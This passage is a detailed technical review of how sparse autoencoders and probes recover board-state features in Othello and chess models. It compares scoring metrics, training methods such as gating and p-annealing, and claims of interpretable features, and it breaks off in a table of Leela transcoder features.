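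The scores in the table are also the best among hundreds of dictionaries, and choosing the best required the true board. Someone looking for unknown features would have to choose by L0 and loss recovered instead. This would have worked reasonably well here, because the highest-scoring dictionaries rebuilt the activations well with few active features. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained dictionaries on Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different strengths. It chose among them by the AUROC of the best feature for each of 93 labelled concepts, 64 of them about where pieces stand, because a low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary captures anything about chess.

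### Pieces on their starting squares

The chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares. For example, a white rook counts on d1 but not on a1. If these pieces were included, a dictionary could reconstruct much of the board without any knowledge of the moves. After White's first move, 31 of the 32 pieces are still on their starting squares, so a feature that is active only near the beginning of the text is precise for nearly all of them.

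Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect with a dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 1, where linear probes find very little information about the board. The dictionary's reconstruction score was 0.52 with the starting squares included and 0.01 without them. The linear probes' score on the trained network fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers excluded both starting squares and empty squares.

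*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, describes this as a case where information is available without the intended representation of the board. It also notes that low coverage means little until someone has checked that the model represents the property at all. The probes provide this check for piece locations but not for some of the strategic properties.

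Excluding the starting squares leaves out some facts that are hard to determine, such as whether White's rook is still on a1 at move 30, which depends on the whole game. It also removes 32 of the 768 properties, and another 32 can never be true because pawns cannot stand on the first or last rank. If the average still divides by 768, the highest possible coverage is 704/768, or 0.92. The probes score 0.98, so their average must leave these properties out. If the features' average still counts them, the true gap between features and probes may be slightly smaller than the scores of 0.48 and 0.98 suggest.

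### Neurons as a baseline

A dictionary is useful only if its features are better than the network's existing units. After submitting the paper, Karvonen applied the same two measures directly to the neurons in layer 6's MLP. OthelloGPT's neurons did surprisingly well on coverage, which suggests that some of them already track squares. They also did well on board reconstruction, though the dictionaries did better. In both games, the amount of board information followed the same trend across layers for neurons, dictionaries and probes. The one exception was the layer 3 chess dictionary, which did very badly, but fewer than 100 of its features were ever active.

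In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained several 8-layer chess models with MLPs of different widths and computed the coverage of the layer 6 neurons. They wanted to build networks with neurons that people can interpret directly. The MLP in a standard model has 2,048 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A dictionary of 4,096 features trained on the residual stream of such a model had a coverage of 0.45. When they made the MLP 16 times as wide as the residual stream, its 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53 with no dictionary.

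The wide model had about as many parameters as the standard model and its dictionary combined. The comparison still favours the wide model's neurons, because coverage uses the best unit for each property and the wide model had twice as many units to choose from. A dictionary of 8,192 features would have been a closer match.

Yang and colleagues also found that coverage usually rose when they made the neurons sparser, either by replacing the smoother GELU function with ReLU or by keeping only the most active neurons, though the sparsest settings were not always the best. Sparsity therefore seems to help separate board facts whether it comes from an autoencoder or from the network's own design. Their results also show that ordinary neurons can reach a coverage of around 0.5 when there are enough of them, so that score alone is not evidence that a dictionary has uncovered something hidden in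 the network.

### Two sets of chess scores

Karvonen and colleagues report lower scores for the same chess pieces and squares in their appendix than in their main table. The best coverage is 0.41 instead of 0.48, and the best reconstruction is 0.67 instead of 0.85. They do not explain the difference.

The other rows help narrow down the cause. The probes score 0.98 in both places, and the scores with random weights also match, at 0.11 and 0.01. A different list of properties or a different treatment of starting squares would probably have changed at least one of these. Dividing by a different number of properties would not affect reconstruction, which compares whole boards. A different way of choosing thresholds could lower both scores, but it would probably have lowered the random-weights coverage too.

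The appendix most likely used fewer or different dictionaries for the trained network, perhaps from an earlier stage of the work. Yang and colleagues report 0.45 for a dictionary of 4,096 features, which lies between the two coverage figures, so neither is implausible. Karvonen's post and the 2026 review both use the higher figures.

The difference matters most for reconstruction. The best dictionary is 0.13 below the probes if its score is 0.85, and 0.31 below if its score is 0.67. Either way, the features together do much better than single features and worse than probes, but only the higher score supports the view that a dictionary recovers nearly the whole chess board.

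### Checks, forks and pins

The scores for strategic properties come from the same appendix, so they may also be lower than the best dictionaries could reach. The table shows 12 of the 14 kinds of property and omits the separate scores for castling on each side of the board. Castling is a joint move of the king and a rook, allowed only if neither has moved before. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own.

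| Property | Probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Reconstruction, random weights | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
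| Opponent threatens a square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Player can legally move to a square | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
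| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Several of the high scores are nearly as high when the network has random weights. The best feature for "player has a queen" scores 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the untrained one, so it is hardly evidence that the dictionary found a representation of the queen. Karvonen and colleagues note that such properties correlate with the move number, since players tend to lose their queens and bishops as the game goes on. Castling also leaves a distinctive "O-O" in the text.

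Some middling results also look weaker beside the random-weights scores. Coverage for "player can give check" is 0.54, but the untrained network's dictionary gets 0.52. A feature that is always active would also get 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of positions. The reconstruction score is only 0.27, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between it and coverage to a lack of features with 95% precision.

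En passant is the most convincing success. The capture is rare, and its legality depends on the previous move and on where the player's own pawns stand. The dictionaries score about 0.9 on the trained network, compared with nearly zero on the untrained one.

The perfect score for check probably depends on chess notation, which marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Bb4+". When White is in check, this sign appears a few characters before the full stop where the researchers take the model's activations. In a five-day project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined the features that detect check well and found that almost none were active when the plus sign was missing from the text. These features seem to carry the symbol forward rather than work out from the position that the king is under attack. An untrained network does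 not carry it forward reliably, which would explain why it scores so badly.

Forks and pins are difficult for both methods. The best single features reach only 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins, and the pin score is not far above the 0.25 that a dictionary gets with random weights. Reconstruction scores are lower still, which means few features reliably indicate a fork or pin, although Karvonen and colleagues found one precise feature for a particular kind of pin. They conclude from the probe scores that ChessGPT probably does not represent forks and pins linearly, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all.

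However, the probe scores for rare properties may be too low. Karvonen and colleagues choose each feature's threshold to get a high F1 score, whereas a probe trained in the usual way learns to give accurate probabilities and so rarely predicts a property that is usually absent. On the untrained network, the best single feature beats the probe on 8 of the 12 properties that describe the whole position. For pins, the feature scores 0.25 and the probe scores 0.00. The feature cannot contain more information about pins than the activations the probe reads, so at least part of the difference must come from how each detector's output is converted to a yes or no. Choosing the probes' thresholds by F1 too would make the comparison fairer and might widen the dictionaries' shortfall on forks and pins.

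### How 0.95 fits with 33 out of 180

The study that reported an Othello reconstruction score of 0.95 differs in almost every respect from Huben's, which found that only 33 features, at best, detected the contents of a square. The two results may therefore be compatible, though they seem hard to reconcile.

| | Huben | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal predictions by the network | about 5% | 0.01% |
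| Layer | 6, later 3 | 6 |
| Features | 1,024 | 4,096 or 8,192 |
| Training activations | about 21 million | 300 million |
| Facts about the board | 180, including empty squares | 128, without empty squares |
| Measure | Features with an AUROC above 0.9 | Average best F1 score; F1 score of the rebuilt board |

The treatment of empty squares sharpens the contrast because it rules out all nine of Huben's original matches. Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries did well at identifying who owns each disc, which Huben's first dictionary missed.

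Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing Huben's count with reconstruction instead of coverage, which is the closer equivalent. If the Othello coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 score of 0.78, a typical best feature that was never wrong when active would have a recall of 0.64. Its AUROC would be 0.82, below Huben's threshold of 0.9. To reach that threshold, it would need a recall of 0.8, which corresponds to an F1 score of 0.89. A dictionary could therefore match Karvonen and colleagues' coverage, and its features together could rebuild almost the whole board, even if Huben would count few of them.

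The larger dictionaries and longer training probably also helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that 8,192 features gave higher scores than 4,096, even when L0 and loss recovered were about the same. The quality of Huben's network is a less likely cause, because the second team got similar results with Li and colleagues' original network. Computing board reconstruction for Huben's dictionary would show how much of the difference comes from the measure alone. About 122 of its features were active at a time, so facts about ownership could easily be spread over several of them.

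## Using the board to compare ways of training dictionaries

Researchers usually support a new way of training autoencoders with L0 and loss recovered. On a game network, they can also measure which method's dictionaries track the position better. Karvonen and colleagues used their board scores to compare the standard autoencoder with two remedies for shrinkage, a known flaw of the standard loss. They devised one of the remedies themselves.

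### How an L1 penalty shrinks activations

The sparsity penalty in the standard loss, known as an L1 penalty, turns off unnecessary features but also weakens the necessary ones. Suppose the correct activation of a feature is *a* and the autoencoder gives it *f* instead. With a squared error, the feature contributes

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

to the loss, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If *a* is 5 and λ is 1, the feature comes out at 4.5. Every active feature loses the same amount, and a feature with a correct activation below λ/2 disappears. Karvonen and colleagues do not square the error, so the amounts differ in their version. For λ below 1, a feature loses nothing if the rest of the reconstruction is perfect, and it loses more as the remaining error grows.

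They measured shrinkage by finding the factor that best corrects the size of the reconstructions:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert_2^2.$$

An unbiased autoencoder has a γ of 1. The values were around 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, which means that a typical Othello reconstruction would fit best if it were 25% larger. The reason for the difference is unclear.

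Shrinkage of this kind does not directly affect coverage, because coverage compares each activation with a fraction of the feature's own maximum. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by 0.8 would leave its score unchanged. A remedy that raises coverage must therefore change which features the dictionary learns or when they are active.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two parts. One part, the gate, determines which features are active, and the other determines how strongly:

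$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}},$$

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature's strength is multiplied by its own gate, which is 1 or 0. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x))) \rVert_2^2.$$

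The penalty applies only to the gate values, so it does not weaken the activations that rebuild the input. But a gate is a step function, and small changes in π leave it at 0 or 1, so the first term gives the gate no gradient. The penalty alone would close every gate. The last term prevents this by requiring the gate values to rebuild the input as well. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these weakened values do not distort the decoder being trained. Gated autoencoders need 50% more compute per forward pass than standard ones.

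### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues' own remedy keeps the standard autoencoder and changes the penalty. Ideally training would minimize L0 itself, but a count does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient. They used

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s},$$

where *s* is the training step. At *p* = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As *p* approaches 0, every active feature costs almost the same whatever its size, and the sum approaches L0. In the earlier example, an autoencoder could rebuild (3, 4) from one feature with an activation of 5 or from two with activations of 3 and 4. The two-feature version costs 40% more at *p* = 1 and 86% more at *p* = 0.2.

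A lower exponent also reduces the shrinkage of strong activations, because the penalty pulls mainly on weak ones. Suppose that most active features have the same activation and that λ changes with *p* to keep the total penalty constant. The pull towards zero on each of these features is then *p* times as strong as under L1. At *p* = 0.2, it is a fifth as strong for these features but 1.26 times as strong for a feature with a tenth of their activation.

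Training starts at *p* = 1 because the L1 penalty is convex and easier to minimize. Below 1 the penalty is not convex, and in early experiments training tended to get stuck in poor solutions, probably because the penalty becomes infinitely steep near zero, so a feature that is weak early on may vanish before training gives it a useful direction. Karvonen and colleagues kept *p* at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 36,600 steps, then lowered it steadily to 0.2.

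They also had to adjust λ along the way. With a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a constant *p*. After each change in *p*, they therefore rescaled λ using the feature activations from recent batches:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum_j \sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_s}}{\sum_j \sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_{s+1}}}.$$

Because p-annealing changes only the penalty, it also works with a gated autoencoder, which gave them four kinds of dictionary to compare.

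### Where board scores and unsupervised metrics disagree

Standard autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently did better on coverage, L0 and loss recovered than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was comparable to that of gated autoencoders, with less compute, and p-annealing and gating reduced shrinkage by similar amounts. On the chess network, however, gated autoencoders had higher loss recovered, so their extra compute is easier to justify by that metric than by coverage.

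It is less clear whether p-annealing is better than gating or just as good. Karvonen and colleagues call the coverage of the two comparable in one place, but elsewhere report clear improvements from p-annealing on the board scores. Any advantage is probably small, because the five designs with similar peak chess scores in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* included plain ReLU autoencoders as well as p-annealed and gated ones. A better training method may improve the score at a given setting without raising the best score found by searching many settings.

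Changing the dictionary size produced a clearer difference between the board scores and the usual metrics. Karvonen and colleagues found that their 8,192-feature dictionaries had higher board scores than their 4,096-feature ones but looked no better on L0 and loss recovered. They take this as evidence that the board scores detect real improvements that the usual metrics miss. However, some of the gain in coverage is automatic, because extra features can never lower coverage, even if they are useless. Comparing the two sizes on a network with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from having more candidates.

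The best level of sparsity is similar under both kinds of metric. As L0 increases, loss recovered rises steeply and then levels off, forming an elbow in the curve. Board scores were highest near this elbow, and Karvonen and colleagues also found the features there easiest to interpret when they inspected them by hand. This is useful for work on language models, where researchers already tend to choose dictionaries near the elbow but have no ground truth to check that choice against.

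### Other penalties on Huben's network

The experimenter who reran Huben's code at layer 3 also tried several alternatives to the L1 penalty and compared them using Huben's count. The L1 penalty gave 29 matches, a smoothed version of L0 gave 38, and keeping only the 85 largest activations gave 34. The highest count, 45, came from keeping the 70 largest activations and shrinking the others to at most 0.5 instead of setting them to zero.

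Part of that last gain may come from how AUROC handles ties. If a feature is exactly zero in many positions where a fact is true, those positions tie with any where the fact is false and the feature is also zero. Small leftover activations can break these ties in the right direction, so the count may have risen without the clearly active features getting any better at tracking squares.

Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of the number of matches. A penalty that compares the square of the summed activations with the sum of their squares left only 7.7% of the variance unexplained, but its best dictionary had 21 matches. A method that chose how many features to keep for each input left 18.5% unexplained and had 43 matches. The comparison is only exploratory, since the experimenter searched the settings partly by intuition and reported the best result for each method. It also used Huben's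 weak network.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries on a task that does not depend on finding a feature for each square. They looked for illegal moves in Othello games without training on examples of them. Their detector measures how far OthelloGPT's activation moves from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2.$$

They compared each step with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the same move number in legal games, reversing the sign so that unusually short steps score high:

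$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The final score is the average of *g* over the four steps from move *t* onwards minus its average over the four steps before, times a constant. The test of this score used 500 games, each with one move replaced by an illegal move or a different legal one and all other moves unchanged.

In the residual stream, the detector distinguished illegal from legal replacements with an AUROC of about 0.68. It did better when the illegal move was on an empty square but flanked nothing (0.76) than when the square was occupied (0.60). At the threshold with the best balance of errors, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. The supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contain far more information about legality than step length captures.

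Cao and colleagues measured the steps between vectors of feature activations instead. They tried eight types of autoencoder, and only some improved on the residual stream. The gated type did best, at about 0.75. In eight of the nine spaces they tried, step length was also a better signal than either the size of the activation or the angle between successive steps.

At default settings, the eight types of dictionary had L0 values from about 33 to 1,808. To compare dictionaries of similar sparsity, Cao and colleagues chose one of each type with an L0 near 219. Five came from Karvonen and colleagues' release, and three were newly trained on rescaled activations. The eight dictionaries' board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. With only one dictionary of each type, the gated dictionary's lead could partly reflect that particular dictionary rather than gating itself.

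The board scores gave little reason to expect gating to beat p-annealing here, perhaps because they measure something different. Step length depends on the sizes of feature activations, which coverage largely ignores, so a dictionary could do well on one task and badly on the other.

### Whether the rankings carry over to language

Researchers choose the board-state properties, so a dictionary gets no credit for finding a real feature that is not on their list. The networks are also tiny, and the rules of the games tightly limit the possible positions and moves. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not generalize and do not show whether the features are useful for anything else.

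One design choice seems to have carried over from chess models to language models. Yang and colleagues found that chess models with wide, sparse MLPs had more interpretable neurons, then built a language model on the same principle. It divides each MLP into many small ones and runs only a few for each token. They report that its neurons were more interpretable than the features of sparse autoencoders.

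*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of training methods on language models. It scores more than 200 dictionaries of seven types on eight metrics, mainly using Gemma-2-2B. One metric measures absorption, where a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might be inactive on a few such words because more specific features cover them.

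| Comparison | Chess and Othello boards | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 against gated and p-annealed | Plain L1 worse at a given setting | Plain L1 worse on most metrics |
| Gated against p-annealed | Similar coverage; gated better on loss recovered in chess | p-annealed better on absorption; gated better on loss recovered |
| Matryoshka against other types | Similar peaks; worse at high L0 | Best on five of eight metrics |
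| Larger dictionaries | Better board scores | Better reconstruction; more absorption in most types |

The board results for the two shrinkage remedies carry over fairly well to language models. In both settings, gated autoencoders scored higher on loss recovered, while p-annealed ones matched or beat them on a measure that uses labels. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports a similar split for autoencoders trained to preserve a language model's predictions. Their prediction loss was comparable to that of other autoencoders, but they scored lower on several SAEBench metrics, including absorption.

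The board scores did not show the advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders, the nested design. One possible reason is that Matryoshka training protects general features from more specific ones, while the lists of pieces and squares contain only specific facts. But coverage should also fall if a feature for "knight on f3" is inactive whenever a feature for a larger configuration is active, so one might have expected Matryoshka training to help. Model size is another possible explanation. ChessGPT's activations have only 512 dimensions, and Matryoshka autoencoders did worse than the others mainly at L0 values of 150 or more, which is a large fraction of 512. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also found that the Matryoshka advantage on one metric disappeared in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model than Gemma-2-2B.

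Some SAEBench metrics are unreliable, so a board result that disagrees with SAEBench is not necessarily wrong. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the metrics. One measures whether turning off a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On synthetic data, a dictionary that was perfect by construction scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this metric. Scores on another metric fell as training went on. Matryoshka autoencoders lead on both of these metrics, but their advantage is probably real, because they also lead on absorption and two other metrics without such serious problems.

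Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. SAEBench therefore cannot yet show whether board-based scores rank closely related methods correctly.

Synthetic data removes uncertainty about which features a dictionary should find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with some features correlated and others active only when a more general one is. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly, while a design that picks features one at a time gave the best reconstruction but poor recovery. As on the board, supervised probes did better than any dictionary, with an average F1 score of 0.97 compared with 0.88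 for the best autoencoders. Since every feature in this data is a linear direction, the gap between probes and dictionaries on the board need not mean that game networks represent positions in an unusual way.

Even when the true features are known, though, rankings can differ between studies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite order on the same synthetic benchmark. With 100 active features, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, had an average similarity of 0.83 to the true directions, while Matryoshka autoencoders had 0.38, the lowest of four types. The rankings probably differ because the two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery.

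Board comparisons could be just as sensitive to these choices. Training each type of dictionary with several random seeds would show how much coverage varies. Many of the dictionaries needed may already exist, since Cao and colleagues scored 516 dictionaries covering 257 combinations of settings, and those that share a combination differ only in their seeds.

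## Features found by inspection that nobody had probed for

Coverage and board reconstruction only measure how well a dictionary captures board properties that researchers have already specified. To find anything else, researchers have to examine individual features and work out what activates each one.

Researchers usually start by running the model on many games and collecting the positions where a feature is most active. They then guess what these positions have in common. The last step is to write code that checks the guess on a large sample, including positions where the feature is weakly active or inactive. Many published descriptions of features in game models don't include this check.

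### Why top examples are not enough

A guessed description of a feature can fit a handful of positions by chance, because there are so many possible descriptions. If a researcher looks at 16 positions with 1,000 descriptions in mind, each true of 70% of all positions, about three of the descriptions will fit all 16 even if the feature has nothing to do with any of them.

Top examples also show only the strongest activations. About a fifth of the positions where feature 172 in Karvonen's chess dictionary is active have no black bishop on g4, although the feature would seem to require one if judged by its top examples alone.

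Top examples also don't show how often a description is true while the feature is inactive. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) described one feature in the last layer of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine, as marking the starting square of the network's top-ranked move. When they checked this in code, the description was true of 88% of the squares where the feature was active. But the feature was active on only 1.7% of all the squares that fit the description, so it must respond to something much narrower.

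Once someone can label what a single feature detects, a linear probe can detect it at least as well as the feature does, since both compare a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold. Unlike probing, inspecting features can suggest labels nobody had thought of.

### A run of discs in Othello

Huben found his most striking feature while looking at features that were close in direction to a probe but poor at detecting the state of that probe's square. Its activations formed two clusters, which suggested that it distinguished something, but the clusters did not match whether the square was empty or who owned the disc there. On the boards where the feature was most active, white discs filled every square from F2 to F6. It was also partially active when white discs filled E2 to E6.

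Huben described this feature but did not report how often the run was present when the feature was active, or how often the run was present when the feature was inactive. The partial activation is hard to interpret from a few boards. The feature might respond to vertical runs in general, or the directions for neighbouring columns might overlap. Measuring its average activation for runs in each column, and for runs with one disc missing, would help distinguish these explanations. A test should also check whether the feature responds to white discs or to one player's discs, since the network represents discs by owner.

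A probe for this run would be easy to train, but there was no reason to choose this run in advance. The board has 96 possible lines of five squares, so covering all own and enemy runs would take 192 probes, as many as covering every possible content of every square. Longer runs and other shapes would add many more.

It is unclear how common such features are. Huben found Othello boards hard to read by eye and did not examine the vast majority of his features.

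### Tactics and mirrored squares in ChessGPT

Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their features tracked only surface properties of the text, such as particular characters. They also picked out several that seem to depend on the board position.

One feature is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. The paper reports precision above 0.95 for this feature and the others illustrated with it, but doesn't report recall. Rook threats to a queen are not among its 140 coded strategic properties. The closest is whether the player to move can capture the queen, but a feature that accurately detects only rook threats could still score badly on that property. If rooks made a quarter of the possible queen captures, a perfect detector for those would have an F1 score of only 0.4 for queen captures in general. A probe for rook threats would need only a new label, which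 code can generate from the board.

Another feature is active when a player blocks a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned, meaning it cannot leave the diagonal without exposing the king. Karvonen and colleagues again claim high precision and give no recall. A probe could look for this too, but neither method would necessarily show that ChessGPT understands pins, because these moves can be identified from the notation alone. A player in check must move the king, capture the checking piece or block. The text marks checks with a plus sign, king moves with "K" and captures with "x". After a bishop gives check, a reply with neither "K" nor "x" must therefore be a block, and the blocking piece is always pinned. Kutasov and Steinberg found that features for check depend heavily on the plus sign, so it would be worth testing this feature with the sign removed as well.

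Karvonen and colleagues described two more features "subjectively", based on the games that activated them most. One seems to detect that an en passant capture is available. In their example, White has just advanced a pawn from c2 to c4, beside a black pawn on b4. They did not test this feature separately, but their scores for en passant were high only on the trained network, which supports the description. They had also trained a probe for en passant, so they had already thought to look for this property.

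The other feature is active for a knight on e2 or e7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which would be a white knight on e2 when Black is to move and a black knight on e7 when White is to move. If so, ChessGPT represents some squares, as well as pieces, relative to the player to move.

This idea is appealing, but only a few examples support it. The researchers compared features with the board only when White was about to move, so their scores leave out the e2 half and cannot confirm the idea. A probe could easily find each half, but Karvonen's earlier probes would not have shown the connection because he trained separate sets for White's and Black's moves. Flipping the board for Black's moves and training one probe on both sides' moves would test the connection directly.

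### A claimed feature for stable discs

Du and colleagues report features in OthelloGPT for *stable* discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. They associate stability with long-term planning, although their network was trained only on random games. They labelled every square in 104,000 positions as stable or not and counted a match whenever a feature had an AUROC above 0.8 for the stability of one square. Most matches were in layers 2 to 4, which they take as evidence that the middle layers represent stability.

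The definition of a stable disc is too simple to support this. A disc counts as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior with eight stable neighbours, whatever the discs' colours. Suppose White holds the corner a1, Black holds b1 next to it, and c1 is empty. The black disc counts as stable, but White can flip it immediately by playing at c1.

The interior part of the rule has no effect if one applies it outwards from the corners. Every interior square has at least three interior neighbours, so no interior disc can be the first to qualify. This would explain why all the squares in Du and colleagues' lists of top scores are on the edge. In practice, a disc is "stable" under this rule if an unbroken line of discs of any colour along the edge connects it to a corner. A network can compute this from which squares are filled, without tracking flips.

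The label also becomes more common as the board fills, so a feature that tracks only the stage of the game can do well. Suppose squares fill independently at random times, and a square counts as stable once *n* particular squares are full. The best feature that simply turns on at a fixed move and stays on would have

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (n+1)^{-1/n}\right).$$

The AUROC is 0.75 for a corner (*n* = 1), 0.81 for a square two steps from the corner (*n* = 3), and 0.83 for a square one step further along. The last two are above the threshold of 0.8.

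Du and colleagues single out features 108 and 349 as likely to encode stability. Of the board's 28 edge squares, feature 108 matches 24 in layer 2 and feature 349 matches 26 in layer 4, with listed scores between 0.83 and 0.86. A feature that scores about the same for nearly every edge square probably tracks how full the board or its edges are, rather than which discs are safe from being flipped.

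Two other features in layer 2 reach 0.95, each for a different corner. The stage of the game alone can't explain scores this high, but a corner counts as stable as soon as someone plays there, so these features are better described as detectors for occupied corners.

The results also vary between Du and colleagues' two seeds. Among the features they list, layers 2 to 4 contain 72% of the matches for the first seed but 55% for the second. With the second seed, two features each keep matching several squares through layer 8, which fits poorly with the claim that later layers stop representing stability. Du and colleagues acknowledge the variation and suggest that these features may represent edge or corner configurations instead, which seems the better interpretation given the definition.

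Their layer-by-layer maps of disc colour use ten seeds but have other problems. The AUROC threshold of 0.7 is low, and the maps combine matches for empty squares, own discs and enemy discs, so a bright square may show only that features detect whether it is occupied. The maps also add up matches across seeds, which hides whether the seeds agree. A square with ten matches in one seed and none in the other nine looks the same as a square with one match in each.

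Du and colleagues compare these maps with ones labelled as linear probes, and conclude that autoencoders reveal more distinct features than probes do. However, the second set of maps counts MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 to the probe direction for an own disc, so it does not show what the probes can decode. A similarity of 0.2 is higher than expected by chance in 512 dimensions, but the alignment is weak, because at that threshold only 4% of the squared length of a neuron's weight vector lies along the probe direction.

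The comparison is therefore between autoencoder features and individual neurons, and it uses a different measure for each. It does not show that probes miss anything, and Du and colleagues did not train a probe for stability even though they already had the labels.

### Looking for plans in Leela Chess Zero

Leela's network receives the board position directly instead of having to work it out from a list of moves. Its input is 112 grids of 8×8 numbers, with 13 grids for each of the last eight positions and eight for other information, such as castling rights. A feature for a knight on f3 would reveal little about the network, because the knight's location is already in the input.

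Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked instead for features that distinguish good plans from bad ones. This distinction has no exact ground truth, because the choice of good and bad lines of play relies on the network's own evaluations.

For each starting position, Poupart generated a line of good moves and others with worse moves. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position in one of the lines. Its 2,048 features are in two groups: common features *c*, meant to describe the starting position, and differentiating features *d*, meant to describe the plan. Along with the usual terms, training minimises

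$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1,$$

where + marks the good line and − the bad one. The first part penalises common features that differ between the two lines. The second penalises differentiating features that are active in both. Training also includes a linear classifier that has to tell good lines from bad ones using only the *d* features.

If this worked, the *d* features should distinguish the lines well and the *c* features should not. Poupart tested this with linear classifiers on new positions. The F1 score was 0.566 with the *d* features, 0.537 with the *c* features and 0.578 with both. The paper's text reverses the order of *c* and *d*, but the difference hardly matters. With equal numbers of good and bad lines, random guessing would score 0.5, so the features contain little usable information about which plan is better.

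Poupart also describes two cherry-picked features based on their top-activating examples. One seems related to protecting pieces. In one position it is active on the king, on a traditional safe square for the king and on the path between them. The other seems related to rook threats, and in one position it is active on a square where a black rook could give check. Poupart did not check either description in code. Researchers could train probes for both concepts, since a program can label protected pieces and rook threats, but a probe for good plans would still need the engine's evaluations as labels.

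Inspection can also go wrong. One feature in the dictionary is active on almost every square in positions from one line of play and inactive in another example. Its top positions would have a lot in common simply because they come from the same game.

### Newer work on chess and Go engines

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves and represents each square of the board as a separate token. Each activation therefore belongs to a particular square. Some features that were hard to interpret from whole positions became clear when the researchers saw which squares were active.

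They also avoided cherry-picking by annotating the first 20 features from each of two layers. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. Their captions cover 38 of these 40 features. They call six uninterpretable and a seventh not fully interpretable. The others include features for squares where the player's knight can give check and for enemy knights pinned by a bishop.

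This suggests that a large share of the features are interpretable, but Monroe and colleagues relied on top examples and did not test the descriptions in code. Some descriptions are also quite loose, such as "either long castling or tension between" two particular pawns.

Lin and colleagues wrote code to test the features they named in Leela. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table shows some of their transcoder features.

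| Description | Rule tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | Opponent's knight is on the square | 100% | 100% |
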